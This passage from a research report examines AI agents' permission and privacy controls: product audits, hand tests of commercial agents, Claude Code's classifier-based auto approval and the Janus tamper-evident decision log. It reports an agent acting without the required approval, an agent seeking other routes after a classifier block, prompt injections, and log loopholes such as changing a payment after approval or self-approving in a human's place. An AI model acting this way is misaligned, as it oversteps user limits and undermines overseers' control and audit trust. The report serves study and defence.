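Jenkins and colleagues argue that agents acting for several people will need ways to obtain group consent and to negotiate when people disagree. They leave open whose consent should count when an agent's actions affect someone who has never used it. South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by users with different permissions.

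Information-flow labels are a partial answer. If the friend's passport number carried the friend's own list of permitted recipients, a message with both travellers' details could go only to companies that both had approved. But somebody would have to ask the friend, and one refusal could block the booking for both. Labels also do little to stop private information from being inferred from other data. Jenkins and colleagues mention a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule shows when a home is empty, which affects everyone who lives there, not just the person who set up the assistant.

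### Who is responsible

If the hotel's agent sells the travellers' dates to an advertiser, the blame could fall on the hotel, the travel company that chose it, the maker of the user's agent or the company behind the language model. Jenkins and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a three-day workshop with 30 experts, say the difficulty lies in applying existing law. The GDPR places duties on whoever controls the use of personal data, and the EU's AI Act places others on the providers and deployers of AI systems. These roles are not easily assigned when one company supplies the model, another the tools and a third the agent that made the disclosure. Kochar and colleagues also leave open which parts of an agent system count as controllers of data and which as processors acting on a controller's behalf, a question they defer to future work.

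Responsibility also requires the ability to intervene. Jenkins and colleagues say that a person overseeing an agent needs enough information to understand what is happening, and the power and authority to stop it. The travel company's contract may give it the authority to stop the hotel's agent, but the logs that would reveal the sale belong to the hotel. Jenkins and colleagues call for research on how to allocate responsibility along such a chain. That research should identify which decisions and resources each company controls, what evidence is needed to judge its part in an incident, and when the duty to monitor, intervene or compensate should pass to another company.

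## What users and auditors can inspect and change

To correct an agent's permissions, a person first has to find out what the agent may do and what it has already done. Five things need to be available:

- the rule in force at the moment
- the default, which applies until somebody changes it
- who set the rule, which could be the user, an employer or the company that makes the agent
- the decisions the system has made under the rule, including actions it allowed without asking
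- a way to change the rule that takes effect

In the keyboard sale, Robb knew he had chosen "always allow", but he learned what the agent had decided under that rule only after a buyer came to his home.

A change can also fail to take effect. Kochar and colleagues give the example of a company that queues a user's data for model training before the user withdraws permission. Unless the software rechecks the user's preference when it reaches the data in the queue, the data will be used for training even though the settings screen shows that the user has opted out.

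### What 30 products document

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited the privacy controls of widely used AI products. They started with the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies and two other makers of popular chatbots. Four of these 22 had no suitable product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. A language model collected the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, a second agent rechecked each page, and the researchers reviewed every page by hand.

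Of the 788 settings and actions counted that let a user, administrator or developer stop or limit something, only 40% had a documented default. The share was 19% for opt-outs that a person has to request from the company. Missing documentation is a particular problem for these opt-outs because there may be no switch in the settings that the person can check instead.

| Control | Products that document it, where it applies |
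|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Limit which apps, sites or files an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Limit logs of what the agent or model did | 13 of 29 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working data | 11 of 28 |
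| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of review by the company's staff or contractors | 6 of 30 |

Most products let people delete data, but far fewer let them refuse particular uses of it beforehand. A missing opt-out leaves a user who objects with no documented way to refuse, though it does not prove that the company sells data or has employees read it.

Kochar and colleagues audited what companies document and did not test whether the controls work. They may also have missed controls that appear only after login, in business contracts or outside the United States. They chose companies for their size and popularity, so the shares they report may differ for smaller companies.

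The number of settings is a poor measure of protection. Databricks' agent-building product had 51 settings and DeepSeek had 9, but a product with many settings that all allow sharing by default would protect most users less than one that never shares data. A control can also do less than its name suggests, as with "temporary" chats that the company keeps for one to 30 days.

### Five agents tested by hand

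Michael and Roesner tested how permission settings work in practice. In May and June 2026, they opened new accounts with five commercial agents and gave them access to a test mailbox or a folder, where the agent allowed this. They asked each agent to do simple tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each setting. They then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

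| Agent | What the user could set | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes acted without asking |
| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | Access to a folder | The app offered no way to revoke the access |
| ChatGPT, chat | Approval of each action | Users could not approve actions in advance |
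| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | The agent used Gmail in its remote browser without asking permission |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Automatic review, on or off | The setting was off by default and covered every tool in the session |

Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's developer console showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

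The label misled users about the rule in force, though an unsent draft does little harm and a request for one could reasonably count as permission to write it. Few users would think to look in a developer console, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool altogether.

In Cowork, a new session started without the folder access granted in earlier ones, but those earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and regained their access when reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, a user could permanently revoke that access only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

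The walkthrough covered few tasks, and the products' internal rules are secret. Its findings describe the products as of mid-2026, and Anthropic has since changed its permission settings. Anthropic now describes three modes for its Chrome extension and desktop app. "Manually approve" asks before each action, "Automatically approve" has Claude review each action for safety, and "Skip all approvals" checks nothing. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), automatic approval was about to become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

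The new modes give users a named alternative to automatic approval, but they also make the "Needs approval" label harder to interpret. *Claude*, Hartherz's short guide for developers, notes that a tool with this label can run without a prompt in automatic mode. Grupo Salinas' *2.2 Modes and Governance* (2026), a company training course, describes the same behaviour and adds that Claude may still decide to ask. If these unofficial guides are right, a user has to check both the tool's setting and the mode to know whether Claude will ask.

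Anthropic says administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can disable automatic approval in Cowork or stop it from being the default. If they only change the default, members who have already picked a mode keep it, and any member can switch during a session. Cowork now also runs on the web and on phones, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, so the problem with folder access may have changed or disappeared.

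### How Claude Code approves its own actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before every file change and command unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automatic approval as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which the software decides:

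1. It applies any matching rule the user has set to allow, ask or deny.
2. It allows most reading, and most edits to files in the working folder.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

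Claude Code makes exceptions to step 1 for very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python command. It ignores these because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return. Instructions planted in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, but it sometimes lacks the information to determine what a command will do. For example, it blocks a forced deletion if the folder's name appeared only in the output of an earlier command.

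The terminal shows the current permission mode, but a phone connected to the same session may not. If someone at the computer switches off all permission checks, the phone still shows the previous mode.

Anthropic documents the default settings in detail, and a single command prints the classifier's complete default rules. The starting mode, however, depends on the plan, the provider, the software version and any administrator's settings. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform get different defaults. Built-in tools run without approval, but tools from MCP servers need it. Anthropic says the approval requirement keeps a tool newly added to a server from running unnoticed.

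Claude Code lists the actions it recently blocked, and the user can approve one and retry it. When the classifier blocks an action, the only reason Claude usually receives is "Blocked by classifier." The list doesn't include harmful actions that the classifier allowed, so the user would have to find those in the session's transcript.

If the user switches modes while the classifier is checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required that check. Users cannot change the mode by asking Claude in the chat, so the agent does not control that decision. A limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", is less secure. The classifier enforces it by rereading the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message. Yue believes compaction removed her instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm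 guarantee.

### Is the classifier safer than a person?

Anthropic argues that many people had stopped reading permission prompts. Users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the original one.

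The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers refused only 6. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. That may exaggerate the gap, but probably doesn't explain all of it. A more important limit is that every command in the study was dangerous in itself, so the study didn't cover ordinary actions that go beyond what the user approved. Auto mode stopped very few of those in Li and colleagues' test of Conleash.

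Anthropic has since added a rule that addresses privacy more directly: the classifier should block outgoing content that contains sensitive details unless the user's own messages authorised sharing them with that recipient. The study did not measure this rule separately. The rule would cover a selling agent's message that included a home address, but the classifier would still have to judge whether "sell my keyboard" authorised sending the address.

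Anthropic's other evidence is harder to interpret. Among real sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average with the checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier's effect.

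After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, attacks designed to find its weaknesses got past it 7% of the time, down from 12%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Records written before the action

An auditor needs a record of the exact action the agent proposed, the version of the policy that applied, the decision and the reasons for it, who gave any approval, and what happened next. A list of recent refusals is not enough. The system should record the decision before the action takes place, because if the agent's software records it afterwards, a crash or a hijacked agent can leave the action unrecorded.

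Agentao already logs decisions before actions start. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, adds a log that an outsider can check. (Brigham and colleagues' system for testing permission assistants has the same name but is unrelated.) Arslan's Janus works in five steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do and the facts the decision depends on, such as the amount of a payment.
2. Janus writes this proposal to its log.
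3. Fixed rules decide, using only information in the log. If a rule requires an answer from a person or a checking program, Janus waits and logs the answer.
4. Janus logs the decision with its grounds and the policy version.
5. Only then may the action go ahead.

Each record also contains a code that depends on the record before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *p*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

Here *H* is a one-way function, *p*ᵢ is a fingerprint of the record's content and *m*ᵢ holds details such as its time and type. Changing one record would change its code and every later code. Janus also signs groups of records. An auditor with the log and one public key can therefore detect altered, missing or reordered records, and can recompute every decision without running the language model again.

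Records missing from the end are harder to detect, because a shortened log looks like one that stopped earlier. To detect the loss, an auditor needs a signed list of the log's parts or another source that shows where the log should end. A company that holds the signing key could also write a consistent but false history. Outside witnesses could prevent this by countersigning the log as it grows, but Arslan has not built that feature. Janus therefore currently protects users less when the company itself falsifies the log than when someone else tampers with it.

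Arslan killed the process that runs the agent's work at 144 points, and at 81 in a further test. Each time, the work resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. Checking a log of 100 million events took about four minutes. A decision added about 5 milliseconds with an empty log and one task at a time, but 66 milliseconds with 256 tasks at once, well over the 25-millisecond target.

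### A lending agent with and without Janus

Arslan tested Janus with an agent that handled 50 invented loan applications under a limit of €5,000. Twenty were ordinary, 12 asked for more than the limit, 10 contained prompt injections and 8 were malformed. One call to a language model extracted the details and another recommended whether to lend. A plain agent and an agent governed by Janus then acted on the same model outputs.

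| Set-up | Over-limit loans approved | Paid by the plain agent | Paid with Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the model's instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit only in the policy, currency unit left out | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Limit only in the policy, currency unit stated | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Everything approved, using details extracted in the first run | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Everything approved, using details extracted in the second run | 21 | 21 | 0 |

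The result in the first row is a fair objection to the whole system, because putting the limit in the instructions worked just as well. The second run is unreliable because deleting the limit also deleted the only statement that amounts were in cents, so the model rejected many ordinary loans. In the third run, three of the six over-limit approvals involved no attack, and happened because the model assessed the loans as reasonable.

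The zeros in the last column come from a short program that compares each amount with the limit. The experiment shows that every refusal left a record that an auditor could recompute. It does not show that Janus makes better lending decisions, because, as Arslan points out, a plain agent with the same limit check would also have refused the loans.

Janus can hold back an action itself when the agent uses MCP tools. The tests with a real model used another route, on which Janus could record a refusal but relied on the agent's own software to hold back the action.

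### Accurate records of inaccurate claims

Janus bases its decisions on what the agent declares and does not check the declaration against its source. In the first run, two applications with planted or conflicting figures led the model to declare a request for €4,000 in each case. Arslan had labelled the true amounts as €40,000 and €60,000, though the second label is debatable. The model that recommended loans rejected both applications. When the always-approving program replaced that model, Janus paid €4,000 on each. Across the two always-approving runs, Janus paid seven loans whose declared amounts the applications did not support.

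Privacy rules can also fail when they rely on an agent's description of its own data. If an agent declares that a message contains "pickup details" but omits that it includes a home address, a rule about addresses will not apply. The log would record the false description as the agent gave it. GAAP avoids this for stored items by not letting the model label them.

A log can also pass every check even though it contains an unauthorised action. While designing the loan experiment, Arslan found that Janus tied a person's approval to an attempt at an action, but not to its content. An agent could ask to pay 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while waiting, and use the approval for the larger payment. Each record was valid by itself, so the audit program accepted them all. Jing had found a similar defect in the four-role system.

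Arslan changed Janus to lock a proposal when requesting approval for it, then found and closed five ways around the lock. An outside reviewer later found that an agent could use its own name to give an approval required from a human. An auditor therefore has to check that the completed action matches the approved one and that whoever approved it was entitled to do so.

### Evidence that contains personal data

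A more complete audit record reveals more about the user. Kochar and colleagues warn that an access log containing full requests can preserve a conversation after the application has deleted it. Even a log with only an operation number and a decision describes what a person's agent did. Kochar and colleagues would keep such records only as long as they are needed for the task, unless the user chooses otherwise or the law requires longer retention.

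Recording less gives auditors weaker evidence. GAAP's disclosure log shows who received an address, but an auditor also needs the facts behind a decision to recompute it. A fingerprint of those facts isn't enough to recompute the decision, and it may not keep them private. For example, someone could recover a five-digit door code from an ordinary fingerprint by trying all 100,000 possibilities.

Janus encrypts people's data and can erase one person's data by destroying the key, much as LinEra does for memories. The chain of records would stay intact, but an auditor presumably could no longer recompute decisions that depended on the erased facts. Arslan has not built a way to dispose of records whose retention period has ended.

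Another option for users who want to keep the history is to limit access to it. Kochar and colleagues suggest separate permissions for the agent and for the screen that displays the history, so that the user can inspect past actions without the agent drawing on them in new tasks. The restriction also has to cover summaries and search indexes made from the history, and some administrators may still be able to bypass it.

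The law can require a company to keep logs even if the user would prefer deletion. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically. Arslan reports that, after an amendment adopted in July 2026, this duty applies to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. An assistant that sells keyboards or books restaurant tables would not usually count as high-risk.

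The Act sets different retention periods for documentation and logs. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 requires them to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. The ten-year rule doesn't cover logs, so a lender needs another justification for keeping applicants' details in its agent's logs that long.
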